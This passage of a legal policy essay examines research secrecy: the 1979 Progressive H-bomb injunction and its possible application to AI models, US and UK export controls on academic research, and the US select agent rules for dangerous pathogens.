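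Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and build a bomb sooner. About 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had the weapon, which suggested to him that the knowledge was not as easy to obtain as the magazine claimed. He saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

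His central argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly banning the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war. He compared the article to the troop movements in *Near* and distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and threatened little more than embarrassment if released. He also noted that the government had a specific statute this time, though he would have granted the ban without one.

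Warren's reasoning is weakest in applying the legal test to the evidence. He found that the article "could" shorten the time a country needed to build the weapon, yet he concluded that publication would cause direct and immediate damage. A country that learned the design would still have had to build the industry needed to make the weapon. The disparity of risk doesn't solve this problem, because it allows a small chance of an enormous disaster to justify a ban, and the government could make the same argument about almost any information on a sufficiently dangerous technology.

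Warren was reluctant to issue the order and first proposed mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a senior lawyer or retired judge. The magazine's lawyer replied that its editors would not compromise on press freedom, according to the Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren then banned publication of the restricted parts of the 3,350-word article until trial. He believed no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

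The magazine soon had new evidence that the information was already public. The government had mistakenly declassified two reports on hydrogen weapons, which sat for several years in the open section of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three of the concepts at issue. Newspaper and magazine articles had also discussed some of these concepts. In June Warren refused to lift the ban. In his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he treated the press articles as speculation and held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports.

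The ban ended after other newspapers published the information and the government gave up the case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, as Parker (2009) recounts in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The magazine had planned to run it in its May issue, so the ban delayed publication by about six months.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit simply dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), so no higher court decided whether Congress can make privately produced information secret from the moment it is created, or whether combining public facts can create a secret. No court decided whether the government could have prosecuted Morland after publication. Parker notes that judges still draw on Warren's opinion in classification cases, but other courts are free to reject it.

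### How the test narrows a ban

The Restricted Data rules do not require the government to choose the mildest measure that would work. The test for prior restraint imposes much of that requirement, because the government has to prove that the particular material it wants to suppress would cause the harm. This kept the ban narrow even in a case the government won. The order covered only the technical passages, and the magazine could still publish the rest and criticize the secrecy system. Warren also aimed to keep the temporary ban as short as possible and considered whether the deletions would hamper public debate.

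Under the test, it also matters whether a ban would prevent harm, and silencing one magazine prevents none if the information is already available elsewhere. The magazine lost on this point in June because Warren thought its article was still more accurate and complete than anything else in print. The argument was much stronger after other newspapers published the information.

But Warren's reasoning only partly matches the least restrictive means requirement. A court applying that requirement would also ask whether the government could prevent the harm without restricting speech, for example by guarding plutonium or limiting exports of equipment. Warren recognised how much industry a hydrogen bomb requires, but he did not consider whether controls on materials made the ban unnecessary.

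The test also limits only bans imposed before publication. A writer who fears prosecution afterward may drop an article without any court order, which would leave no case for a judge to decide. *The Progressive* ended up in court because it asked the government to check its facts, which gives other writers a reason not to ask.

### Whether an AI model could contain Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue that the reasoning in the *Progressive* case could apply to AI. If a model gave a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon, the instructions might be Restricted Data even if the model had pieced them together from public sources, much as Morland did. If a company keeps the model's weights private, they think perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data, because the company can filter them. Open-weight models are much harder to filter, so if users could retrieve weapons information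 from one, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data as soon as training put the information in them.

On this view, the government could go to court to stop a developer from releasing such a model. It would have to act before release, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Zhang and Henderson add that the federal Act might override state rules on the same risk, such as parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms.

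A developer would break the law only if it had at least "reason to believe" that the information would cause injury. Zhang and Henderson think this would be easy to show, because Warren inferred the magazine's knowledge largely from the harmfulness of the article, and because AI companies have publicly warned that their models may soon pose nuclear risks. The comparison is doubtful because Energy Department officials had told *The Progressive* directly that this article would help foreign nations, whereas a company's general warning about future models doesn't show that it knew what a particular model contained.

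A private tester who gets a model to describe a nuclear weapon may have produced Restricted Data, and cannot easily check whether the description is right when the correct answer is secret. One solution is to test with the government. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the AI company Anthropic had been working since April of that year with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to probe its model Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

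Private testers can also work on questions other than weapon design. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes tests by a contractor, Nemesys Insights, that began with how non-state groups might acquire or use illicit nuclear and radiological materials. Zhang and Henderson worry that informal contacts with the government may work for a handful of large companies but not for smaller developers. They want published thresholds and a clear route to a government evaluation. Legal protection for testers would probably also help. Without it, developers have a reason not to look for weapons information, since finding some would give them knowledge that could make them liable, and not looking lets them plead ignorance.

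The Act may also be a poor basis for regulating AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists it among the "somewhat less promising" of the government's existing powers and concludes that a comprehensive system would probably need new legislation. The Restricted Data rules cover only nuclear information, so they would not reach a model that helps someone make a pathogen or attack a computer network. The words "all data concerning" weapons also fit a written design better than model weights, which are numbers that can generate a design on request. Whether weights count as speech is also unsettled, and the answer would determine how far the prior restraint test protects their release.

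The broadest objection is that, as AI models improve, Warren's reasoning could turn many general-purpose models into nuclear secrets. He treated Morland's skill in combining public facts as part of what set the article apart from its sources, and AI systems could make that skill widely available. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that some models may already be "born secret", and they ask whether restricting information is still the right tool. They suggest that governments may do better to intervene at later stages, between knowing how a weapon works and having one. Those stages are demanding for hydrogen bombs, which even Warren accepted could not be built in a basement.

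## How export and secrecy rules leave open research uncontrolled

Congress made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the American and British governments leave most other research alone if scientists carry it out openly. They do this mainly by excluding open research from the export rules, which leaves officials less to decide. The difficulty is where the exclusions stop, which differs between the two countries. American rules generally exclude research that scientists are free to publish, whereas British rules can apply until the day of publication.

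### The Corson report

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to improve its weapons, and some people proposed tighter controls on what scientists could tell foreigners. Export rules already required government approval before anyone passed certain technical data to a foreign national, even in conversation. Researchers found these rules vague and hard to understand. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

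In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), Corson's panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of militarily useful technology and had given intelligence assignments to some of its exchange visitors. But universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss. The panel was especially concerned about "know-how", the practical skill a visitor gains by working on a project for a long time.

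The panel weighed this small leak against the harm secrecy could do. Controls could slow research, keep results from reaching American industry and the armed forces, and make it harder for universities to train scientists. They might also achieve little, since the Soviet Union had many other ways to get the same information, some beyond American jurisdiction. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy". It accepted that the balance could change as university scientists moved into work with military applications.

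It recommended leaving university research completely unrestricted unless a technology met all four of these conditions:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
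4. The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

The fourth condition rules out controls that would fail anyway because a foreign laboratory could provide the same information.

The panel wanted the government to consider classifying research that would demonstrably lead to military products within a short time. For the few other cases that met all four conditions, which it called gray areas, it allowed two milder restrictions, both by written agreement with the university. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from a project, but not from classrooms or university buildings. It could also ask to see a manuscript when the author sent it to a publisher and request changes within 60 days, but the university would remain free to publish. The panel advised officials to count these restrictions and not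 to use export rules for gray areas in government-funded research.

This minimum-necessary standard is more exact than the Atomic Energy Act's because the panel specified both when a restriction is justified and how far it may go.

### Directive 189

President Reagan chose a simpler rule in September 1985 with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive applies to fundamental research that the federal government funds at universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes industrial development and proprietary research.

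Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work. The agency must decide whether to classify it before awarding the grant, and must review its grants periodically afterwards.

The phrase "maximum extent possible" gives an agency little guidance on its own. Allowing classification as the only form of control protects open research more than that phrase does. Classification involves formal procedures, and a university that learns about it before the award can turn the project down, as most universities did with classified work when Corson's panel reported. Researchers who know at the start which rules will apply are also less likely to avoid a subject out of fear.

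Reagan's rule has no equivalent of the panel's gray areas, so an agency worried about a moderately sensitive project has to choose between full secrecy and no control. That gives the agency a reason to look for other tools.

The directive also leaves room for export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article on how scientists received the directive, described a loophole in it and in the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers. The ban on restrictions other than classification has an exception for whatever "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide. Export control laws are statutes, so the directive alone does not exempt any research from them. It also does not cover privately funded research or give researchers a way to appeal.

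### What the American export rules exclude

Universities have often read Reagan's directive more broadly than its text allows. In a handout, COGR (2001), an association of American research universities, credited the directive with excluding university-based fundamental research from export controls, leaving no restrictions on who takes part, has access or receives the results. But the exclusion depends on the export regulations, which the agencies that wrote them can amend.

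The two main sets of export regulations are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items. Both exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, although the State Department's research exclusion is narrower and applies to work at accredited American universities. The exclusions do not cover equipment, so a laboratory that ships a controlled instrument abroad may still need a licence.

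Researchers can lose the exclusion by accepting limits on publication. For example, if a company pays a university to develop a sensor and the contract lets the company veto any paper about it, the results no longer count as fundamental research because the scientists aren't free to publish them. If the sensor technology is on a control list, the professor may then need a licence even to explain it to a foreign doctoral student in the same laboratory. American law calls such a conversation a "deemed export" and treats it as an export to the student's home country. Researchers usually keep the exclusion if the company only delays publication briefly to check a draft for patentable ideas or its own trade secrets.

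A project can also lose the exclusion by limiting who may take part, for example under a government contract that restricts access to the project and its results. So even the mild restriction that Corson's panel suggested for gray areas, barring people of certain nationalities from a project, could now bring the project under export rules.

The test does not depend on how dangerous the results are. Scientists may share a hazardous finding with foreign colleagues if it is unclassified and they are free to publish it, while a fairly harmless trade secret might need a licence if it is on the control list. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. The advantage is that a university can usually tell whether its research qualifies by reading its own contracts, and can keep the exclusion by refusing certain terms.

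### The dispute over the British bill

British export controls date from 1939 and for many years covered only physical goods. In 1998, after an inquiry into arms sales to Iraq, the government proposed extending them to "intangible" transfers such as emails and software. A parliamentary committee objected that ministers had no clear idea how large the problem was. Universities UK, which represents the heads of universities, began working on the issue that year and put its case to another committee in 2001.

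The protests grew when the Export Control Bill reached the House of Lords. Times Higher Education's *UUK speaks out against bill that 'curtails freedom'* (2002) reported that academics might need permission to publish their work or appoint foreign research students. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, warned that the law would cover most of his department's field, including cryptography, fast networks and neural networks, according to Telepolis' *Knowledge Transfer Controls and Academic Freedom*. Universities UK accepted that ministers did not intend to interfere with research, but worried about how a later government might use the same powers.

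In April 2002 the House of Lords voted 150 to 108, against the government, to exempt some academic research from export controls, according to the UK Parliament's *Export Control Bill* (2002). The amendment covered information that academics shared in the ordinary course of teaching or research, unless it involved military technology or weapons of mass destruction. Ministers replied that an academic could then lawfully send research on electric-shock batons to a government that used them for torture. They offered a weaker clause that only required the minister to "have regard" to the need to avoid unreasonable restrictions on publishing information or sharing what was already public. The House of Commons rejected the Lords' amendment by 288 votes to 129 on June 24, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament.

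Robert Key, the Conservative who led the opposition in that debate, argued that protecting publication would not cover most of what researchers do. They exchange rough drafts and false starts, and they discuss early results in closed seminars. Key pointed out that the bill would let him publish the design of a device for jamming satellite navigation on his website, where the Taliban could download it, but would require a licence before he described the device at a closed NATO conference. He also mentioned an academic who had developed encryption software with scientists in Norway and Israel. Officials had told the academic that such exchanges would need a licence in future, and Key predicted that the research would not get done.

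Negotiations resumed in July. Baroness Miller, who led for the Conservatives in the Lords, rejected a draft that would have let the minister interfere whenever he or she was "satisfied" that it was necessary. She then rejected four more drafts in about six hours because she thought each still left the decision to the minister's opinion. By July 24, both Houses had accepted a compromise, which became section 8.

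### What section 8 protects

Section 8 of the *Export Control Act 2002* lets export orders restrict research communication, publication and the sharing of public information only as far as necessary. This protection covers everyone, including company scientists.

The wording on scientific research addresses Key's complaint about unpublished work. But the section does not mention teaching, which the Lords' amendment had covered, so a lecture is clearly protected only if its content is already public or is part of ordinary research communication.

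The section even allows the minister to restrict information that is already public. Lord Moser asked when that could be justified. Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, found it hard to imagine a case, but suggested that a fact might be generally known yet unavailable to a particular country or company that would misuse it.

Under subsection (2), the minister decides whether an interference is necessary after considering the reasons for it and the need to respect the freedom. Sainsbury told the Lords (Hansard) that the minister would have to identify each interference and the reason for it, and consider whether the control was proportionate. A court could strike down an order if the minister skipped these steps.

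Miller said she had accepted the compromise on condition that courts could review the minister's decision "on the merits", and that Sainsbury had confirmed this. In such a review, a judge would ask whether the control was necessary. But Sainsbury said only that a court could ask whether a person "acting not unreasonably" could reach the minister's conclusion. The wording of subsection (2) supports his version, since it gives the decision to the minister. A researcher might do better to rely on the right to freedom of expression, because British judges then assess proportionality themselves, even if they give ministers wide discretion on security.

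Another gap in Section 8 is that it limits only "control orders", the general rules that ministers make under the Act. It does not cover how officials should decide individual licence applications. Nor did it limit the EU's regulation on dual-use exports, which applied directly in Britain while the country was a member.

No court seems to have ruled on section 8. In the nearest recent case, in 2025, the High Court refused to let campaigners challenge the government's decision to keep exporting parts for F-35 fighter aircraft that Israel might use in Gaza. The judges held that the decision was for the government, not the courts, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to export of military parts that might be used by Israel* (2025). The case involved an international alliance and an ongoing war, so it doesn't settle how judges would treat a rule about scientific papers. But it suggests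 that they would hesitate to overrule a minister who argued that an export control was vital to security or foreign relations.

### The exemptions from the European Union

In practice, British researchers rely more on two exemptions, one for information in the public domain and one for basic scientific research. Both come from the EU's dual-use list and still apply in Britain. The Export Control Organisation's *Guidance on Export Control Legislation for academics and researchers in the UK* (2010) explains them.

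Information is in the public domain if it is available "without restriction upon further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction. A book or an open website qualifies. Material does not qualify if readers must register for it or buy it from a supplier who controls who gets it.

Under the 2010 test, basic scientific research is work undertaken "principally" to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and not "primarily" directed towards a practical aim. The government's current guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, is stricter. It requires that the work be "solely" for new knowledge and excludes work that addresses a specific technical problem. Many projects have both scientific and practical aims, so they could pass the 2010 test and fail this one. Key complained in 2002 that applicants for public research grants had to describe how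 their work would benefit its users, which made it harder for them to claim the basic-research exemption later. The Dutch government also read the exemption narrowly when it required an export licence for research on influenza.

Both exemptions have limits. The basic research exemption does not cover technology on the military list. Research on neither list may still need a licence if the sender knows or suspects that the recipient will use it for weapons of mass destruction.

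The government's *Export controls on academic research* includes a worked case that a researcher could easily misjudge. A British scientist plans to work with an aerospace company in East Asia to study the surface electrical properties of a material under low-energy microwaves. The description matches nothing on the control lists, but it is a roundabout way of describing radar stealth material, which the dual-use list covers. The basic research exemption does not apply because the project has a commercial partner and an apparently practical aim, and the public-domain exemption does not apply if the partners don't publish.

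### A manuscript sent abroad for peer review

Suppose engineers at a British university have designed an accelerometer that works at more than 100 times the force of gravity. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and this kind is on the dual-use list because it can help guide missiles. The engineers write a paper detailed enough to count as controlled technology, and a journal editor wants to send it to a reviewer in Brazil.

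The basic research exemption doesn't cover the engineers' work, because they set out to build a working device. Under the current guidance, the public-domain exemption applies only once the public can read the research, so until controlled research is published, anyone who sends it abroad for peer review or publication needs a licence. Sending it without one is a criminal offence, and the maximum penalty for breaching export controls is ten years in prison.

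The Export Control Joint Unit, which handles licences, added this wording on August 2, 2024, according to WorldECR's *Updated UK guidance* (2024). The 2010 guidance had already warned that an intention to publish does not put a paper in the public domain, and that peer review "may" fall outside the exemption. The update turned that possibility into a requirement, and universities now repeat it to their staff. The University of Liverpool, for example, tells researchers that they need a licence to share controlled technology overseas through peer review.

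The result is close to the one Key ridiculed in 2002. The engineers need permission to show the paper to one reviewer, who will normally keep it confidential, but anyone in Brazil can read it after publication. They normally need no licence if the journal and its reviewers are all in Britain, because nothing is exported. To submit the paper to a foreign journal, they do need one, and a refusal would stop them from publishing there. The licence can therefore work as a form of vetting for foreign journals, although the government says it does not aim to vet scientific papers.

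One argument for the requirement is that reviewers can see sensitive details that the public never will, because journals reject many papers and authors may remove such details before publication. Also, if a stated intention to publish were enough, someone could email blueprints abroad and call them a draft. But officials could reduce much of that risk by asking for evidence of a genuine submission, which would interfere less with ordinary research. Peer review is surely communication "in the ordinary course of scientific research", so a minister who imposed this requirement through an order under the 2002 Act would have to find, under section 8, that no milder measure would be enough. The guidance cites section 8 as a further protection for academic freedom but doesn't explain how it applies to peer review.

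An American team with the same paper would probably need no licence. If its work counted as fundamental research, the exclusion would cover the results before publication as well as after. The Commerce Department's rules also treat a manuscript sent to foreign reviewers or editors as published if the team intends to make it public once the journal accepts it. The team might need a licence if a sponsor had the right to block the paper, or if the accelerometer were a military item under the State Department's rules.

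British researchers have more freedom in face-to-face conversations at home, because Britain has no deemed exports.

| What the engineers do with the accelerometer design | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Email the manuscript to a reviewer abroad | Licence needed | No licence if the work is fundamental research |
| Share the paper after open publication | No licence, unless there are specific concerns about weapons of mass destruction | Generally no licence |
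| Explain unpublished work to a foreign student on campus | Licence needed only if they know, or the government tells them, that it is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad | No licence if the work is fundamental research; otherwise possibly a deemed export |

How much the British rule hinders researchers is hard to judge without knowing how many seek a licence for peer review, how long they wait, and how many choose a British journal or leave out details to avoid applying. Corson's panel wanted the American government to keep this kind of record for its own restrictions.

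### How Directive 189 has fared since 2001

After the September 2001 attacks, American universities reported more limits on publishing and on foreign researchers in government-funded projects. Agencies increasingly labelled research "sensitive but unclassified", which restricted it without formal classification, the intermediate control that Reagan's directive had left out.

In June 2008 John Young, the Defense Department official in charge of research and purchasing, ordered staff to stop restricting the results of fundamental research unless the department classified them or the law required otherwise (Aftergood, 2008, *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*). His successor, Ashton Carter, issued nearly identical instructions in May 2010. Carter also told managers not to set up unclassified fundamental research projects in a way that would make them subject to export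 controls, publication limits or limits on foreign researchers (Aftergood, 2010, *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*). This second instruction mattered because a badly drafted contract could accidentally end a project's export exclusion.

Both memoranda nevertheless widened the directive's exception. Reagan had allowed other restrictions only where statutes provided for them, whereas Young and Carter also allowed those required by regulations and executive orders. The executive branch can write regulations and orders itself, so an administration could add a restriction without a new statute and still comply with the memoranda.

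Later in 2010 President Obama issued an executive order on controlled unclassified information, a category of unclassified material that agencies must still protect. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, urged the National Science Foundation to support Directive 189 and to discourage using the new category as an intermediate barrier. The National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023) concluded that the category had "blurred the lines" around fundamental research.

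The Defense Department instead wrote its contracts so that a project involving controlled unclassified information does not count as fundamental research. The directive still applies to fundamental research, but fewer projects qualify. A university that takes on such a project may need stronger computer security and a physical security plan, even though the work is unclassified.

More recent policy has focused on people and money. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, directed agencies to protect government-funded research from foreign interference. Later guidance requires institutions that spend at least $50 million a year in federal research money to set up security programmes that include export-control training and rules on foreign travel.

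The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, went further in January 2026. Its *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* presented the new measures as protection against foreign influence and theft of intellectual property. According to AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026), the department will not fund organisations on its list of Chinese military companies, or those with a documented history of stealing intellectual property. Each year it will spot-check every fundamental research award that already has security conditions and at least 25 per cent of the others. A House of Representatives committee had recommended versions of these policies after finding what it called a "troubling" number of defence grants involving organisations tied to China's defence industry. University associations had opposed a bill based on the committee's findings,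 and Congress left it out of the annual defence act.

In March 2026 the department updated the factors its staff must use to review proposals for foreign influence, as set out in Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). None of this stops a scientist from publishing, but Directive 189 protects the "conduct" of unclassified research as well as its reporting, and a condition on whom a scientist may work with affects that conduct. Carter had told managers to avoid limits on foreign researchers. A review that counts a foreign partnership against a proposal can discourage the partnership without banning it, much as investigations by the National Institutes of Health made scientists reluctant to work with Chinese colleagues.

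The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, continues in this direction. It calls for automated vetting of research proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. The administration also promises to remove outdated export controls and reduce excessive classification. Its stated aim is to "protect without inhibiting" research, but the strategy's research security measures include nothing like Reagan's rule that an agency must either classify fundamental research or leave it unrestricted. On the day the strategy came out, the Pentagon announced that it had called on 30 American academic institutions to review their ties with foreign organisations, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*.

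## Licensing dangerous pathogens without closing research

The US select agent programme regulates the possession of dangerous pathogens and toxins, while export rules mostly depend on whether scientists are free to publish. A laboratory needs federal approval to hold a listed agent, but the licence doesn't restrict what its scientists publish. Congress also promised researchers that the agents would remain available and that security would match the risk. Both promises are vague, and researchers have probably gained more from narrow exemptions that specify who is excused from which rule.

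### How the programme works

According to the National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*, the programme began with a 1996 law that required the Health Department to list organisms and toxins that terrorists could use and to regulate their transport. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the controls to possession and use. When drawing up the list, the Health Secretary must consider how badly an agent harms people, how it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments work against it.

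Under the US regulations in *Select Agents and Toxins* (eCFR, 2005), a university that wants to start research on Ebola virus must appoint a responsible official and write plans for security, safety and emergencies. The official and every scientist with access to the virus need approval after a check by the Attorney General. The university's registration lasts up to three years and covers one site, named agents and named activities. The university needs approval before it changes any of these. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) must authorise each shipment of the virus in advance, and inspectors may arrive without notice.

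In September 2009 the US select agent programme had 388 registered organisations and 13,609 people with access, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). The White House requested the review after the FBI blamed an Army scientist for the anthrax letters of 2001.

### What Congress promised researchers

The 2002 law, now in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, provides for "appropriate availability" for "other legitimate purposes" as well as research and education. The parallel law on animal and plant diseases, the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*, has the same clause.

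The availability clause is more useful in one respect than the nuclear command to regulate minimally, because someone could check whether laboratories that want an agent can get it. But the Secretary decides how much availability is appropriate. The clause also doesn't mention cost, so it is arguably satisfied even if a university that may lawfully hold anthrax can't afford the alarms.

The clause on security "commensurate with the risk" is weak too, as the repeat checks on staff show. The statute requires a new check at least every five years. Approvals lasted five years in 2009 and now last at most three. A minimum-amount clause would have required the Secretary to find that five years was too long before shortening them, but the risk clause doesn't. The three-year limit is also the same for every agent, so it isn't scaled to risk.

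Congress used stronger language in 2002, but only for projects already under way. It told the Secretary to phase in the first rules on a timetable that would "minimize disruption" of those projects.

The statute comes closest to a minimum-necessary standard in its treatment of medical products. An approved product that contains a select agent, such as a botulinum toxin drug, is exempt unless the Secretary determines that further regulation is "necessary to protect public health and safety". A product still in trials is subject to the rules until the Secretary finds them unnecessary. The Secretary must decide within 14 days after the applicant has applied and shown that the trial is authorised. A company with an approved product therefore has a presumption against further regulation that a university laboratory lacks.

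### Who escapes the rules

Scientists can ask the Secretary to exclude a weakened strain or a less potent toxin, but they must supply evidence that it doesn't pose a severe threat. If the Secretary refuses, they can ask for reconsideration and must receive written reasons. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* lists the strains that officials have excluded after consulting experts and reviewing studies. A listed exclusion appears to cover every laboratory, so one successful application can exempt a whole line of research. The controls apply again if anyone restores the strain's virulence.

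The rules themselves contain some exclusions. For example, they exempt clade II monkeypox virus, but only if the laboratory can identify its sample as clade II.

The rules exempt small amounts of toxins. A principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. An earlier version of the rules set lower limits of 0.5 and 100 milligrams. Because the limit applies to each investigator, ten unregistered investigators in one building could together hold ten times as much. Anyone who passes on an exempt amount must still record who the recipient is and why they need it.

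Quantity limits would make no sense for living agents. The National Research Council explained that someone could take an undetectable amount from a vial and grow a large volume within hours or a day. It therefore thought counting vials of bacteria or viruses gave a false sense of security, and recommended controlling access instead. The current rules partly follow this advice. Laboratories must record the current amount of each toxin, while for living agents they record the quantity acquired and each removal from storage. But they must still audit a whole stored collection when its principal investigator arrives or leaves.

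Hospitals need a different exemption because they can't know in advance which patient will have plague. A diagnostic laboratory that finds the plague bacterium in a sample doesn't have to register, but it must telephone the authorities immediately, keep the sample secure, and destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days. Without this exemption, every hospital would have to register or stop testing for the diseases that the government most wants to detect.

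The Secretary can also exempt a laboratory that is helping with a public health emergency, but only for 30 days, renewable once. That may be enough to identify an outbreak, but it's short for developing a treatment.

The rules for viruses cover genetic material that can produce an infectious virus, but this boundary may leave out something dangerous. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticises the programme for covering only whole genomes and not shorter sequences of concern. A narrow rule avoids restricting much ordinary genetics research, but someone could try to assemble a virus from pieces that are not regulated individually.

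### Concentrating security on the worst agents

In 2009 the list contained more than 80 agents, all under the same security procedures. The National Research Council argued that this diluted attention to the most dangerous ones and might make the country less secure. It recommended sorting the agents by their potential as weapons and relaxing the procedures for those that posed less risk.

President Obama adopted much of this in Executive Order 13546 of July 2010. He acknowledged in the order that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". He told the Health and Agriculture Departments to create a top tier, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the worst potential consequences, and gave them 27 months to issue final rules. The Health Department published its amendments on October 5, 2012, three days late.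 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had a general duty to regulate lightly, took more than 16 years to simplify licence renewal for research reactors, so a presidential deadline may have helped researchers more than such a duty.

The Health Department's rules now list 44 entries, 13 of them in Tier 1, including anthrax, Ebola, plague and botulinum toxin. The Agriculture Department lists further animal and plant agents. Smallpox has extra requirements.

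| | Every select agent | Tier 1 | Smallpox viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Government background check | Also the laboratory's own assessment before access, and continuing monitoring | Also a Top Secret clearance for unescorted access |
| Barriers | Locked storage, separate from public areas | At least three barriers | At least four, including a perimeter fence |
| Response to a break-in | Plan for removing intruders and reporting thefts | Alarms, with responders within 15 minutes or barriers that hold until they arrive | Also guards on site at all times |

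This differs somewhat from what the Council recommended. Tier 1 adds requirements for the highest-risk agents, but a laboratory that works on a lower-tier agent still has to register, screen its staff and meet the basic security rules. The order asked the departments only to "consider" shortening the list, and laboratories holding three newly regulated viruses, including the one that causes SARS, had to declare them by December 2012. Tiering may still have spared some researchers the strictest requirements, which officials might otherwise have imposed on everyone after the anthrax letters.

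Obama's order also dealt with duplicate rules. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how government agencies that work with select agents had added stricter programmes of their own. The National Research Council heard complaints about inconsistent requirements and repeated inspections. The order directed agencies to review their own security rules every year and, "as appropriate", to revise or rescind any that went beyond the select agent regulations. This made the regulations something like a ceiling as well as a floor, which is close to a minimum-necessary standard. But the order, by its own terms, creates no enforceable rights, so a laboratory can't use it to challenge an extra requirement.

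### What the rules cost

The clearest sign that the rules hindered research is still the fall in anthrax papers per million dollars that Dias and colleagues found after 2002. They also studied which organisations wrote papers together, and found that the rules had not pushed research into a few large institutions that could afford to comply. More organisations took part after 2002, and they collaborated more.

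But authors entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on the unregulated bacterium used for comparison. The rules may have driven people out, or new money may have attracted scientists who wrote one paper and moved on.

American scientists also published more joint papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decline is odd because such anthrax research largely falls outside the strictest controls. Scientists may have avoided foreign partners out of caution even where the rules didn't require it, which would be a chilling effect. Alternatively, American laboratories with new grants may have had less need of partners.

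The surge in funding makes this evidence hard to interpret. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* reported that bioterrorism funding at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases would rise from $270 million in fiscal 2002 to between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion in 2003, roughly a sixfold increase in one year. If the number of papers had stayed the same at first, papers per dollar would have fallen to about a sixth even without new rules. The measured fall for anthrax, from 17 papers per million dollars to 3, was almost that large. The match is partly a coincidence, since the institute's money covered many diseases and the study covered more than one year, but it shows how much of the rules' apparent effect could come from funding alone.

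To separate the effect of the funding from that of the rules, the study would have needed to compare against an unregulated organism for which research funding rose just as suddenly.

Testimony from laboratories suggests that at least part of the burden is real. Elizabeth Casman, a co-author of the study, said that the researchers she spoke to all complained about paperwork, according to Discover's *Study*. The National Research Council pointed to guards, cameras, card readers and alarms. Grants often paid to build secure laboratories but did not cover the full cost of running them, so the Council proposed separate funding for security and compliance. That would keep the rules as strict while removing one reason for a university to give up the research.

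Counts of papers also miss cultures that laboratories destroyed to avoid the rules. The 2002 law required anyone holding a listed agent to notify the government within 90 days of enactment, and an old, unused collection would have been easier to destroy than to register. Investigators may want a lost strain years later, for example to compare it with one from an outbreak. Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, he faced prison and large fines and ended up with a record that could keep him out of the military. His case gave other scientists a good reason to destroy samples when in doubt.

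### Whether the rules prevent attacks and accidents

In 2008 the FBI concluded that a researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute had carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. He died that year in an apparent suicide, so the case never went to trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had legitimate access, and better security against outsiders would not have stopped him.

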